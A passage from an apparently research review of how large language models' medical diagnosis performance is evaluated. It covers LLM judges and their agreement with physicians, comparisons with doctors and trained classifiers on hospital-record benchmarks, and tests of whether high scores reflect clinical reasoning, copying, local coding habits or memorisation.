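Agreement also depends on which doctors count as the standard. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies of various medical tasks, in which judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. Reporting only the first figure would make the judge look much more reliable.

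Doctors do not score diagnoses consistently. In the Johannesburg study by Bassett and colleagues, diagnosis scores from a jury of three language models had a correlation of 0.68 with those from specialist panels that had read the patients' records. A second group of specialists, who like the jury saw only the reference and the model's answer, rescored 30 cases, and their scores had a correlation of 0.40 with the panels' scores. With so few cases, the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.66, so this is weak evidence that the jury was better than the second group. It does suggest that a single doctor's scores are an unreliable standard for tuning a judge.

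A judge that works on one set of cases may not work on another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude and Gemini as judges on five clinical tasks. Each model had at least one task on which it agreed with physicians less than they agreed with each other. GPT-5 was the most generous judge on teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but on another set of diagnostic cases it scored answers 15 points lower than physicians did. Correcting for leniency measured on one benchmark could therefore make scores on another less accurate.

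*AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of second opinions, recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. In EDBench-CP, for example, recognising that two names mean the same heart attack is a different task from deciding whether an extra diagnosis would lead to harmful treatment. The judge could be good at the first and bad at the second, which would not show in a single agreement figure.

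### When the judge changes

Replacing the judge can change the scores even if the tested model's answers stay the same. *ASCENT*, which originally used GPT-4.1 as the judge, shows where the changes come from by having GPT-5.2 reclassify the same 313 diagnoses.

| GPT-4.1's verdict | GPT-5.2: correct | GPT-5.2: too specific | GPT-5.2: too broad | GPT-5.2: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 220 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
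| Too specific | 21 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| Too broad | 7 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

The two judges agreed on 84% of the diagnoses, but F1 was 0.08 higher with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 accepted 28 answers that GPT-4.1 had labeled too specific or too broad, and rejected only 5 that GPT-4.1 had accepted. Only two answers were correct according to one judge and in the "other" class according to the second. Most disagreements were about how exact an answer had to be, and only doctors could decide which judge was right.

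A shift of 0.08 is larger than many of the gaps between models. In EarlyDx, for instance, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 are 0.03 apart. A more lenient judge may raise every model's score without changing the ranking, but scores from papers that use different judges are not comparable. EDBench-CP is prone to this problem because Wu and colleagues fix the rubric but let later users choose any sufficiently capable model as the judge.

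### Judges that grade their relatives

A judge may also favour answers from its own model family. The EarlyDx judge is Qwen3.5-27B, and the model with the highest F1 is a trained version of Qwen3.5-4B. In Almasoud's study of rare diseases, GPT-5.1 graded its own diagnoses. Almasoud argues that a reference answer and a rubric leave little room for favouritism, and that any remaining bias would affect all four arrangements of the model equally. The second argument is reasonable for comparing the arrangements, but it doesn't make the reported 50% accuracy more reliable.

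So far, there is little evidence that models favour their own answers in this kind of grading. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* found no systematic preference in the four tasks it examined. In *ROUNDS*, the residents agreed with GPT-5-mini on 78.9% of its ratings of its own answers and 81.0% of its ratings of other models' answers, although the first figure is based on only about 20 ratings. This may be because a short list of diseases contains few traces of a model's style.

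In EarlyDx, wording shared with the reference diagnoses is probably a greater concern than shared ancestry. The trained model learned from thousands of these diagnoses and tends to write its own in the same form, so the judge rarely has to recognise a paraphrase in its answers. The untrained models get credit for a synonym only if the judge recognises it. Any true matches that the judge missed would therefore mainly lower the untrained models' scores. The judge's lenient instructions should limit this bias, and publishing each model's F1 under the second judge would show whether any remains.

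### What a benchmark should disclose

A paper that uses an LLM judge should name the exact version and publish the full prompt, including the rule for answers that are too broad or too specific. Li and colleagues do this well. Their judge is an open model fixed to one version, and they release its prompt, settings and saved decisions, so other researchers can keep using it. If a company withdraws or alters a commercial judge, nobody can score a new model in exactly the same way.

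The judge should list the pairs it matched as well as count them, so that a doctor can find its mistakes. At least two doctors should check a sample of these pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample should include answers from every model in the comparison and exclude the cases that the builders used to write the rubric. For each model, the paper should report how often the doctors agreed with each other, how many of the judge's matches they rejected and how many true matches the judge missed. If the leading models are only a few points apart, the paper should also give their scores under a second judge from another company.

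## How do current models compare with doctors and with trained classifiers?

Given the same hospital records as doctors, the best general-purpose models now name the diagnosis about as often, and in several studies more often. A small model trained on one hospital's diagnoses can score even higher on that hospital's answer key. Both findings are limited, because the studies included few doctors, most of whom never saw the patient, and because the trained models partly learn how one hospital records its diagnoses.

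### General models on the Boston records

EarlyDx (July 2026) covers some of the strongest commercial models tested on MIMIC-IV. The table gives F1 on the diagnoses that the early evidence supported.

| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on EarlyDx | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, shown five examples | 0.40 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.37 |
| MedGemma-4B (medical model) | 0.32 |
| One clinician | 0.31 |
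| Claude Opus 4.8, no examples | 0.28 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (medical model) | 0.28 |
| Nemotron-550B | 0.25 |
| ClinicalBERT, a classifier trained on EarlyDx | 0.23 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B (medical model) | 0.17 |

F1 penalises long lists, so the small MedGemma scores higher than Claude here, even though it finds 40% of the diagnoses and Claude finds 83%. The order in the middle of the table is also uncertain. When Li and colleagues scored a random sample of 1,000 test encounters, Nemotron got 0.33 and GLM-5.2 got 0.25, the reverse of their order in the main results.

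EDBench-CP, from November 2026, tests only open-weight models, which researchers can download and run on their own computers. The best of the ten, Qwen3.8-27B, was right in about half of the 400 chest-pain cases. It scored 3.33 on the five-point scale, compared with 2.97 for Llama 4 Scout, which has four times as many parameters. The three models adapted to medicine did no better than the best general models of similar size. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between most models and their neighbours in the ranking.

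Neither benchmark includes the newest commercial models. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tests some of them on its own cases, and they name the correct diagnosis only slightly more often than the models they replaced. Accuracy rose from 86.2% with GPT-5.5 to 87.4% with GPT-6 Astra, and from 89.2% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 90.7% with Claude Opus 5.5. The gains were much larger on a stricter measure that also requires the model to ask every essential question and take all the right clinical actions. GPT's score rose from 16.8% to 24.3%, and Claude's from 16.8% to 28.8%.

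Park and colleagues also found that the best models scored close together on their invented patients. The ten models they tested scored from 0.29 to 0.73 on an F1 weighted by severity, but the top four were within 0.06 of each other. Newer models would probably do somewhat better on EarlyDx too, but we won't know how much better until someone tests them.

### Classifiers trained on the hospital's codes

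A trained classifier reads the note and gives every code on a fixed list a probability, rather than writing an answer as a chatbot does. It learns to do this from earlier notes and the codes the hospital assigned to them. In CliniBench, Grundmann and colleagues compared three such classifiers with twelve generative models. They trained the classifiers on 67,000 to 119,000 notes from the hospital-wide records, depending on the ICD version.

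The table shows how often the patient's first-listed code appeared among a model's 20 answers. It also gives F1 averaged over codes, so a rare code counts as much as a common one.

| Model | First-listed code found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GatorTronS (classifier) | 80.9% | 18.5% |
| BioMedBERT (classifier) | 78.2% | 14.6% |
| M2-BERT (classifier) | 60.8% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 51.6% | 13.1% |
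| Qwen2-72B-Instruct, shown five similar patients | 53.0% | 17.6% |

GatorTronS has 345 million parameters, about 1/200 as many as the Qwen model. Its lead is more striking because standard classifiers of this type process only the first 512 tokens of a note, and the average note was longer.

Training on the same hospital's codes helps because the classifier learns which diseases are common there and what the coders tend to record. Suppose Boston coders usually add high cholesterol and long-term drug treatment for patients with diabetes and high blood pressure. A trained classifier would put both codes among its 20 answers for the invented patient, even if her note mentioned neither. A general model has no way to learn this habit, and a doctor would hardly think of "long-term drug treatment" as a diagnosis.

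The classifier also picks codes directly, whereas a program has to translate a generative model's words into codes and can make mistakes. The generative models wasted some of their 20 answers on near-duplicates such as "Lung Cancer, Lung Carcinoma, Cancer", procedures instead of diseases, and text copied from the note.

Showing a general model similar patients is easier than training it, but it closed little of the gap with trained classifiers. Grundmann and colleagues deliberately gave Qwen an unfair advantage by choosing the five examples whose true codes best matched the test patient's. Even then, it found the first-listed code in only 62.6% of cases. With five random examples, it found the code in 41.6% of cases, a lower share than with no examples.

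Coding habits can't explain everything, since the first-listed code is usually a real disease. But the classifiers may have seen some of the test patients in training, which the paper does not rule out. The generative models, from the Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2 families, date from 2024, and Grundmann and colleagues did not test commercial models because of the data use agreement for MIMIC-IV. Generative models did better than the classifiers at finding rare codes, which have few examples for a classifier to learn from.

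EarlyDx reports the opposite result. ClinicalBERT, trained on the same encounters as the small Qwen model, scored 0.23, well below GPT-5.5, which was not trained on them. The task suited a classifier much less because it required choosing among the thousands of full diagnosis titles in the emergency records, while CliniBench uses between 1,000 and 1,700 short codes. A classifier treats "fracture of left wrist" and "fracture of right wrist" as unrelated labels and needs examples of each, whereas a generative model has already learned that they are nearly the same.

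The two benchmarks together suggest that training on local data matters more than whether the model is a classifier or a chatbot. The best system in EarlyDx is a generative model with only 4 billion parameters, trained on local data.

Classifiers may also depend more on large datasets. Liu and colleagues repeated their coding experiment on MIMIC-III, with 13,137 admissions and seven groups of diagnoses. One measure was AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a patient who has a disease above one who doesn't (0.5 is guessing). CAML, a classifier trained only on these notes, scored 0.78. The small classifier built on a language model's internal representation scored 0.95, presumably because the language model had already learned most of the medical vocabulary elsewhere.

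### Doctors reading the same records

In EarlyDx, a clinician diagnosed 1,000 encounters from the same text as the models and scored 0.31, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.5. The text did not include the history of the present illness or a physical examination, and the scoring penalised reasonable suspicions.

Li and colleagues warn that the clinician's score is not directly comparable with the models' scores. The clinician seems to have worked on encounters with fewer correct answers to find, which lowers precision regardless of the doctor's skill. The number of correct answers available per encounter, calculated as precision divided by recall and multiplied by the average list length, is about 0.8 for the clinician and 1.2 for GPT-5.5. If the clinician had kept the same recall and list length on encounters like GPT-5.5's, the clinician's F1 would have been about 0.43. This is a rough estimate,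 but it puts the model's lead in doubt. When partially supported diagnoses also count, the published scores are almost level, at 0.35 for the clinician and 0.36 for GPT-5.5.

The paper also states that the clinician had the highest recall on supported diagnoses, at 0.68. Its own results show higher recall for GPT-5.5 (0.77) and Claude (0.83), though both models listed more diagnoses than the clinician did.

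In EDBench-CP, four emergency physicians worked through the chest-pain cases and ordered tests as the models did. On the 307 cases that remained after quality checks, they averaged 2.70 out of 5, while Qwen3.8-27B averaged 3.41. Six of the nine models in this comparison scored higher than the physicians. The physicians also spent $613 per case on tests, compared with $105 for Qwen3.8-27B.

A gap of 0.71 points over 307 cases is too large to be explained by the chance selection of patients, but it could easily reflect which doctors took part and how they had to work. All four came from one hospital in Hangzhou, China. They read machine-translated American records in an unfamiliar program and wrote their diagnoses in Chinese, which were graded against what a Boston team had written at discharge. Each doctor saw different patients. The share of time-critical diagnoses they missed ranged from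 25.6% to 50%, so four other doctors might have produced a very different average.

Low effort may also have affected the physicians' results. Wu and colleagues sensibly discarded submissions in which a physician had ordered no examination or had finished in under 30 seconds, but a physician who rushed those cases probably hurried others too. Wu and colleagues present the physicians' results as a first step towards a larger study, and the results support little more than that.

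*Superhuman performance of a large language model* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) offers a better comparison. It tested OpenAI's o1 on 79 randomly chosen emergency department patients at Beth Israel, the hospital that supplied MIMIC's records. *Science* published the study on 30 April 2026, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The published version has 76 cases, but the figures here come from the preprint.

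The model and two specialists in internal medicine each gave up to five diagnoses at three points in the visit. A list counted as correct if it contained the final diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

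This design avoids several of the problems with MIMIC-IV. The notes came from each point in the visit, so nobody had to reconstruct the history from a discharge summary. Two other physicians read the whole record, including later visits, to decide the final diagnosis. They then graded the lists without knowing who had written them. For more than 80% of the lists, they said they couldn't tell whether the author was human.

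At triage, o1 succeeded with nine more patients than the better of the two physicians. At admission, it led by three patients, while the physicians differed from each other by six. The admission text also included the admitting doctors' assessment and plan, and even the triage record had a field for a presumptive diagnosis. The comparison is fair because o1 and the physicians read the same text, but the high scores at admission partly reflect the treating doctors' work.

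The o1 model is two years old, and later models presumably have a larger lead. The study's weakness is its human comparison, since two internists can't represent doctors in general and neither was an emergency physician.

The doctors in all three comparisons also worked without access to the patient. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, one of the researchers in the Beth Israel study, says that at the bedside he can look at patients and "hear the hesitation in their voices". He thinks the models are very good at combining information that a physician has already gathered, but much worse at the rest of the investigation. He sees the result as support for using a model to give a second opinion. The evidence fits that use well, because a doctor who gives a second opinion from the chart does much the same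 job as the doctors in these studies.

### Doctors who did see the patient

Bassett and colleagues compared models' diagnoses with those that ward doctors at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital in Johannesburg made while treating the patients. They collected 539 records of people discharged between March and October 2025, about four fifths of them adults in internal medicine and the rest children. Ten commercial models from late 2025 received the notes, laboratory results, radiology reports and scans. Specialist panels supplied reference diagnoses for 300 of the patients.

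In the nearly random sample of 139 patients, the average diagnosis score out of 5 was 3.45 for GPT-5.1, 3.06 for the weakest model and 2.88 for the ward doctors. Over all 300 cases, every model beat the ward doctors in at least 62% of head-to-head comparisons. The combined score also covers safety and the list of alternatives. If the jury's marks are adjusted to match those of human specialists, GPT-5.1's lead on this score falls from 0.80 to 0.40 points, and the weakest model's falls to 0.17.

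The ward doctors had met the patients, but this helped them little in the scoring, because the specialists who set the reference diagnosis worked from the finished record, as the models did. If a ward doctor based a correct diagnosis on something noticed at the bedside but not written down, it could have counted as wrong. Ward doctors also write for colleagues who know the patient, so their notes are short and rarely list alternative diagnoses. By contrast, the team instructed the models to produce exactly what the jury would score, and tried six versions of the prompt to get the best results.

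None of this explains the whole gap. The models did better than the doctors on the diagnosis itself, where a missing list of alternatives doesn't matter, and doctors on busy wards do make mistakes. The study is good evidence that a model could catch some of these errors. It is weaker evidence of how the same doctors would do with an hour to think about each case.

### Why scores from different benchmarks don't compare

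GPT-5.5 scores 0.40 on EarlyDx and 86.2% on *KlinikeBench*. The two benchmarks use different patients, supply different information and define success differently, so both scores can be correct without either being the model's overall diagnostic accuracy. The table shows how much the definition of success varies.

| Headline result | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| 97.4%, Gemini 2.5 (Sarvari and Al-fagih) | Finding a recorded diagnosis, after a judge has set aside those it considers impossible to infer |
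| 80.9%, GatorTronS (Grundmann and colleagues) | First-listed code anywhere among 20 answers |
| 79.7%, o1 at admission (Brodeur and colleagues) | Final diagnosis, or one very close to it, among up to five |
| About half, Qwen3.8-27B (Wu and colleagues) | Cause of the chest pain named as the primary diagnosis |
| 0.40, GPT-5.5 (Li and colleagues) | F1, which falls with every extra diagnosis |

Suppose a model answers "sepsis, heart failure, pneumonia" for the invented patient, whose main diagnosis is pneumonia. The answer would count as correct under the rules used for GatorTronS and o1, but not under a rule like EDBench-CP's, because it doesn't give pneumonia as the primary diagnosis. Its F1 would be 0.33, since it includes one of her three diagnoses and two she doesn't have.

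A model's results depend as much on the question it is asked as on the scoring. HealthDay (2026) reports a study in which Rao and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 written cases. Every model failed more than 80% of the time when it had to list the possible diagnoses early on, and less than 40% of the time when it had to name the final diagnosis. Results also depend on how the model receives the evidence. In EDBench-CP, every model did better when it received the whole record at once than when it had to choose its own tests. When choosing their own tests, most models achieved only two fifths to four fifths of the improvement that the full record made possible.

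Technical details can matter nearly as much as the choice of model. The Johannesburg team first supplied the radiology reports as images too small to read. Correcting this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score by 0.37 points, while the best and worst models differed by only about 0.5.

Scores can also shift within a single benchmark. The trained model in EarlyDx has an F1 of 0.51 in the main results but around 0.76 in a breakdown by patient group, which includes only encounters with a saved decision from the judge. Comparisons are safe only between systems that answered the same cases under the same rules.

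### What happens outside Boston

EarlyDx, CliniBench, EDBench-CP and the comparison between o1 and the two physicians all use data from one academic hospital. Other hospitals see different diseases. A doctor in Johannesburg seeing the invented patient with cough and fever would think of tuberculosis much sooner than a doctor in Boston. Hospitals also differ in which tests they order, how they write notes and what their coders are paid to look for.

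The trained models could lose the most accuracy at a different hospital. Part of their advantage comes from having learned what Boston staff record, which could become a handicap where staff have other recording habits. Li et al. and Grundmann et al. tested their trained models only on more records from the same hospital, so the size of the loss is unknown. Testing on MIMIC-III wouldn't measure it either, because those records also come from that hospital.

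Li and colleagues found that their trained model scored about the same for men and women, for English speakers and others, and across racial groups, although some groups had fewer than 150 encounters. This is reassuring about fairness within the hospital, but it is weak evidence about other places because the same staff examined all these patients and wrote the records.

General models were never trained on the benchmark's answer key, so they should lose less accuracy than trained classifiers at a new hospital. The Johannesburg results support this, and *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives it more tentative support. The study tested four models on 184 emergency intensive care patients in Shenzhen, China, using reference diagnoses agreed by three senior specialists. Given data from the whole stay, Qiyuan 3.0.1, a model built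 for critical care, was right with its first answer for 64.1% of patients, compared with 59.2% for GPT-5.1, 57.1% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 51.6% for Qwen3-32B.

These scores are modest for such complete records. The team removed stated diagnoses and treatments but kept descriptions of tissue samples and the results of genetic tests for microbes, which can make the diagnosis almost obvious. They also excluded patients whose diagnosis the specialists could not agree on. But the scores don't show that GPT-5.1 does worse in Shenzhen than in Boston, because these patients were very ill, only the first answer counted, and nobody tested the model on comparable patients in both cities.

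The study also shows that a small local trial can't reliably rank two models. In a pilot with 30 patients, Qiyuan led GPT-5.1 by 18 percentage points. With 184 patients, the lead was only 5 points and not statistically significant. A hospital choosing between two models therefore needs several hundred of its own recent cases, with reference diagnoses from its own specialists. The ranking from Boston is probably only a rough guide.

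## Do high scores show clinical reasoning or text matching?

High scores come from more than copying text. Models name many diagnoses that the text doesn't state, and their scores fall when researchers remove the test results that matter for a disease. But none of the evidence shows that models reach their answers by weighing findings as a doctor would, and the most direct test of copying conflicts with other results in the same paper.

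### What would count as evidence

*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) compares medical benchmarks to psychological tests. Psychologists cannot measure depression directly, so they check whether the scores on a questionnaire behave as scores for depression should. Researchers likewise have to infer a model's diagnostic reasoning from its answers alone.

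A test can look right, which psychologists call face validity, and still measure something else. Alaa and colleagues therefore ask for further evidence. A test has criterion validity if its scores predict an outcome outside the test, and content validity if its questions cover the field. Construct validity, in its original narrow sense, concerns what makes some test-takers score higher than others. If reasoning explains the difference, the scores should agree with other measures of reasoning and not simply follow a different ability, such as finding words in a text.

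One proposed way to validate exam questions is to compare a model's score on them with its accuracy on real patients with similar illnesses, taken from hospital records. This is a sensible check on an exam, but a model can also be right about the records for the wrong reasons. Language model benchmarks in general have the same weakness. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on these benchmarks, warns that weak links between tasks and the abilities they are meant to measure lead to poorly supported claims.

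For a benchmark built from hospital notes, each explanation of a high score makes a prediction that researchers can test.

| Explanation | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The model finds diagnoses named in the text and misses the others | Score the two groups separately |
| Local habit | A program that knows only what the hospital usually records does nearly as well | Run such a program, or withhold the evidence |
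| Memorisation | The model does well on records it met in training | Ask it to continue hidden text; use new records |
| Interpreting evidence | The score depends on the findings that matter for each disease | Add, remove or change findings |

Several of these can be true of the same model.

### Copying

A diagnosis in EarlyDx is supported if a specific early finding backs it. To test for copying, Li and colleagues divided the supported diagnoses into two groups. The 43% whose words appear in the model's input are explicit, and the rest are implicit. The last column of the table comes from their main results.

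| System | Explicit diagnoses found | Implicit diagnoses found | All supported diagnoses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 37–65% | General 9–31%, medical 3–6% | General 54–83%, medical 40–53% |
| Model trained on EarlyDx | 74% | 56% | 54% |
| Clinician | 45% | 48% | 68% |
| Program that copies the nearest past case | 22% | 8% | about 15% |

They conclude that untrained models mostly extract diagnoses the record already names. The clinician did about equally well in both groups, which they take as a sign that the clinician reasoned from the findings.

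The columns are inconsistent, however. Every supported diagnosis is either explicit or implicit, so overall recall must lie between recall for explicit diagnoses and recall for implicit ones. The clinician's overall recall of 68% is above both, and the trained model's 54% is below both. An untrained model that found 65% of the explicit diagnoses and 31% of the implicit ones would have an overall recall of 46%, but GPT-5.5's was 77% and Claude Opus 4.8's was 83%. Only the nearest-case program's figures are roughly consistent.

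Li and colleagues don't explain in the paper or its appendices how they matched answers within each group. The judge's saved results contain only counts of matches, so they wouldn't always show which diagnoses were matched when a patient had several. A stricter rule that compared wording would explain much of the discrepancy. It would hardly affect the nearest-case program, which copies old reference diagnoses in the hospital's own words, but it would reject many correct answers from the clinician and the untrained models. A stricter rule couldn't raise the trained model's recall, though, so the two sets of figures probably also cover different encounters.

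If the rule did compare wording, that alone could have created the gap. Suppose a model recognises the invented patient's acute kidney injury. It will probably repeat that phrase if the note contains it, and so get the match. If the note gives only her creatinine, the model has to choose its own words, and "acute renal failure" would count as a miss. A clinician who always used their own wording would lose matches in both groups and show no gap.

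The main results set a lower limit on how many implicit diagnoses the models found. Out of every 100 supported diagnoses, 43 are explicit and 57 are implicit. Claude found 83, so even if it found all the explicit ones, it must also have found 40 of the implicit ones, or 70%. The same calculation gives at least 60% for GPT-5.5 and 44% for the clinician. It assumes that the share of explicit diagnoses was about the same in the encounters each of them diagnosed, but a moderately different share wouldn't change the overall conclusion.

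The finding that untrained models fail when nobody has named the disease does not hold for the two leading models, at least under the matching rule used for the headline scores. Implicit diagnoses may well be harder, as they were for every automated system in the comparison. But we can't rely on the size of the gap or the contrast with the clinician until someone publishes which diagnoses each system matched.

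High recall on implicit diagnoses wouldn't prove reasoning either. The sorting program looked only for exact words, so it would count atrial fibrillation as implicit even if an old problem list included "AF". Claude also had nearly six guesses per patient, and a model can link a symptom to a disease by simple association. In HindAudit, Zhu and colleagues deleted the diagnosis terms from the summaries, and a program that only counted words still identified the diagnosis group for about half the patients.

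### Local habit

A model trained on one hospital's records can also score well by learning what that hospital tends to record. Li and colleagues measured this with two programs that do no diagnosis. One gives every patient the three most common diagnoses in the training data, and its F1 on the supported diagnoses is 0.05. The other copies the diagnoses from the most similar training encounter and scores 0.13. The trained model scores 0.51, so it must have learned something more specific than either program uses.

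They describe the nearest-case program as an upper bound on what a model could score by knowing the hospital's coding habits. That claim is too strong, because a large trained model can learn much finer patterns than a program that copies the nearest case. Their test of the trained model with only the patient's demographic details and chief complaint is a better check. The model scored 0.34, two thirds of its score with the full input, without any vital signs, test results or medical history.

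Some of that 0.34 is legitimate, because a complaint such as "fall, wrist pain" in an elderly patient would suggest a fracture to any doctor. Some of it is copying, since triage complaints can name the disease, and some may be local habit. The test can't separate these three sources. Giving GPT-5.5 the same two lines would help, because it never trained on the hospital's labels.

The evidence therefore adds at most about 0.17 to the trained model's F1. It could add less, because the model learned from full records, and one retrained on complaints alone would probably score above 0.34.

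Li and colleagues removed one type of evidence at a time from 2,000 encounters and measured the change in F1 for each disease. The types that affected F1 were mostly ones that should affect a diagnosis.

| Evidence removed | Diseases with the clearest loss of F1 |
|---|---|
| Radiology reports | Fracture (−0.37), stroke or bleeding inside the skull (−0.24), pneumonia (−0.22) |
| Laboratory results | Acute kidney injury (−0.16), heart attack (−0.08) |
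| ECG readings | Atrial fibrillation (−0.06) |

Doctors would use the same tests to diagnose these diseases, and a model that relied only on complaints and coding habits would not show this pattern. But a radiology report can contain the word "fracture", and an ECG machine can print "atrial fibrillation", so part of the loss may come from removing the disease's name. The result for kidney injury is more informative because a creatinine value doesn't name the disease. The model must have learned that a high value suggests kidney injury, which is a modest inference rather than copying.

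### Memorisation

For EarlyDx, Li and colleagues used a text-continuation test to look for signs that models had been trained on MIMIC text. GPT-5.5 reproduced 6.3% of the ten-token sequences in the hidden parts of radiology reports, and Claude reproduced 3.2%. To allow for stock phrases, they also compared the continuations with unrelated reports and found no ten-token matches. The longest match with the hidden text was only twelve tokens.

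Whether a model can recite a patient's X-ray report is weak evidence of whether it has learned that patient's diagnosis. It could have learned the diagnosis without being able to recite the report, or it could recite a common phrase without knowing anything about the patient.

Li and colleagues give two reasons to think that memorisation did not drive the results. First, Nemotron-550B showed no sign of memorisation, yet it was not the weakest untrained model. But in the main results it had the lowest F1 and recall of the three models they probed, though it beat Claude in a separate sample of 1,000 encounters. Second, they argue that a model that had memorised cases would do well on implicit diagnoses, whereas these models did badly. That argument fails if Claude in fact found at least 70% of the implicit diagnoses.

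Records that no model could have seen are a better test, and the Johannesburg study comes close to using them. Bassett and colleagues took their 2025 cases from paper files and internal hospital systems, so the models are very unlikely to have trained on them, yet all ten models scored higher than the ward doctors. Memorisation may have raised some scores on MIMIC, but models can evidently do well on hospital records without it.

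### Does the score depend on the evidence?

EDBench-CP separates general knowledge from the use of evidence by testing each model under three conditions. In the first, the model sees only the triage record and the rewritten history. In the second, it chooses its own tests, and in the third, it receives the full record at once. With only the triage record and history, all ten models scored within a narrow range. With the full record, every model scored substantially higher, and the differences between them roughly doubled. Wu and colleagues conclude that models differ mainly in how well they combine the evidence and hardly at all in what they guess before seeing it. Alaa and colleagues ask for results like this one, which show why scores differ.

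The three scores also show how much of the available improvement a model achieves when it has to choose the tests. This share is (chosen tests − presentation)/(full record − presentation). For example, a model that scored 2.5 with the presentation, 3.1 with its own tests and 3.5 with the full record would achieve 0.6/1.0, or 60%. Qwen3.8-27B achieved 74%, Qwen3.6-35B 64% and Gemma-4-31B 27%. Consulting more evidence did not by itself improve scores. Lingshu-32B consulted 75% of the available types of evidence and had the lowest score, while Qwen3.8-27B consulted 52% and had the highest.

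The results for individual diseases suggest that models do best when a report states the answer. Overall, the ten models correctly diagnosed 74.8% of pulmonary embolism cases, but fewer than 50% of cases of any other disease. The report of the CT scan that confirms an embolism usually names the clots. When a model ordered this scan, it was right in 84% of cases, compared with 44% when it didn't. Even without the scan, the models did about as well as on other diseases, presumably by using clues such as a high D-dimer.

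Heart attacks and other coronary disease were harder, with 42.0% correct across 128 patients. The model often has to judge whether troponin is rising and whether the history fits. ECG images did not help, even for patients with a STEMI, the type of heart attack that an ECG should show most clearly. In these patients, adding the image changed whether the diagnosis was correct in 82 of 360 attempts, but gains and losses balanced, and accuracy stayed at 45.0%. That may reflect poor image reading more than poor reasoning.

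Missing tests explain only some of the errors. In 45% of the cases that a model failed when it chose its own tests, it also failed when given the whole record. Wu and colleagues found that in many of these cases the model gave a single striking result more weight than the history and the trend.

In one published failure, a patient on dialysis had a troponin 39 times the upper limit. Qwen3.8-27B attributed this to kidney failure, which can raise troponin, and wrote that a further rise would settle the question, but it never repeated the test. It then cited a normal CK-MB, another marker of heart damage, although nobody had measured it, and diagnosed non-cardiac chest pain. The patient had had a heart attack, which the same model diagnosed when given the whole record. Its explanation for the wrong diagnosis was medically literate throughout, which is a reason to be careful about treating explanations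 as evidence of clinical reasoning.

### Scoring the explanation

DiReCT scores a model's explanations by comparing them with physicians' explanations. Suppose the physicians marked four findings as support for the invented patient's pneumonia: cough, fever, crackles and the consolidation on her X-ray. A model cites the fever, the consolidation and her high white cell count. The two lists contain five different findings between them and share two, so the model's score for observations (the Jaccard index) is 2/5.

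Wang and colleagues then check the model's explanations of the two shared findings. An explanation counts only if its reason matches the physicians' and it links the finding to the same diagnosis. If one of the two passes, the model scores 1/2 on the shared findings and 1/5 on all the findings. A low score on the shared findings suggests bad explanations. If only the score on all the findings is low, the model probably overlooked evidence or cited the wrong findings.

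Comparing the model's findings with the physicians' is much more informative than checking the diagnosis alone. When given the list of allowed diagnoses, GPT-4 turbo was right in most cases but identified fewer than half of the physicians' findings, so some correct answers probably rested on partial evidence. The method is also strict. The high white cell count is good evidence of infection, but the model loses marks for citing it because the physicians didn't mark it. The models also received an outline of the diagnostic steps, so a high score would partly show that they could follow a guideline.

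A larger problem is that a model can write a good explanation for an answer it reached in some other way. In EarlyDx, Li and colleagues gave a language model the recorded diagnoses and had it write reasoning that led to them. A clinician reviewed 1,000 of these explanations and judged 76% acceptable, but fewer than a third fully sound.

Writing out the reasoning didn't raise the trained models' scores. When partially supported diagnoses also counted, the 4-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 0.434 if it wrote its reasoning first and 0.446 if it gave only the diagnoses. A smaller version scored 0.287 with reasoning and 0.434 without. Li and colleagues therefore warn against treating the explanations as evidence of a model's reasoning process.

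### Do beliefs move in the right direction?

ER-Reason tests the reasoning process more directly. Mehandru, Alaa and colleagues define clinical reasoning as changing one's beliefs as evidence arrives. They adapted the script concordance test, an exam format from medical education, to 194 real emergency cases. The model receives a short list of possible diagnoses, then one new piece of evidence at a time. At each step, the model scores how the evidence changes the likelihood of a diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), and ranks the list again. Two emergency physicians scored the same steps independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

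The main measure is a weighted kappa, which penalizes larger errors more heavily. If the physicians gave +2, an answer of +1 counts as a quarter of the maximum error and −2 as the full maximum. The table shows this measure for four of the eight models, and the share of cases in which each model ranked the right diagnosis first.

| Model | Agreement on changes (kappa) | Right diagnosis, evidence step by step | Right diagnosis, all evidence at once | Right diagnosis, with physicians' explanations |
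|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.68 | 70.1% | 61.9% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.68 | 69.6% | 61.3% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.66 | 63.4% | 61.3% | 85.1% |
| Phi-4 | 0.54 | 49.5% | 53.1% | 77.3% |

Copying does not easily explain agreement this far above chance, because the same finding can make one disease more likely and another less likely. Still, the best model's final rankings had a correlation of 0.63 with the physicians' consensus, lower than the 0.77 between two physicians' final rankings. The physicians gave the same score in only 52.6% of their ratings, so some of the models' apparent errors are probably reasonable differences of opinion.

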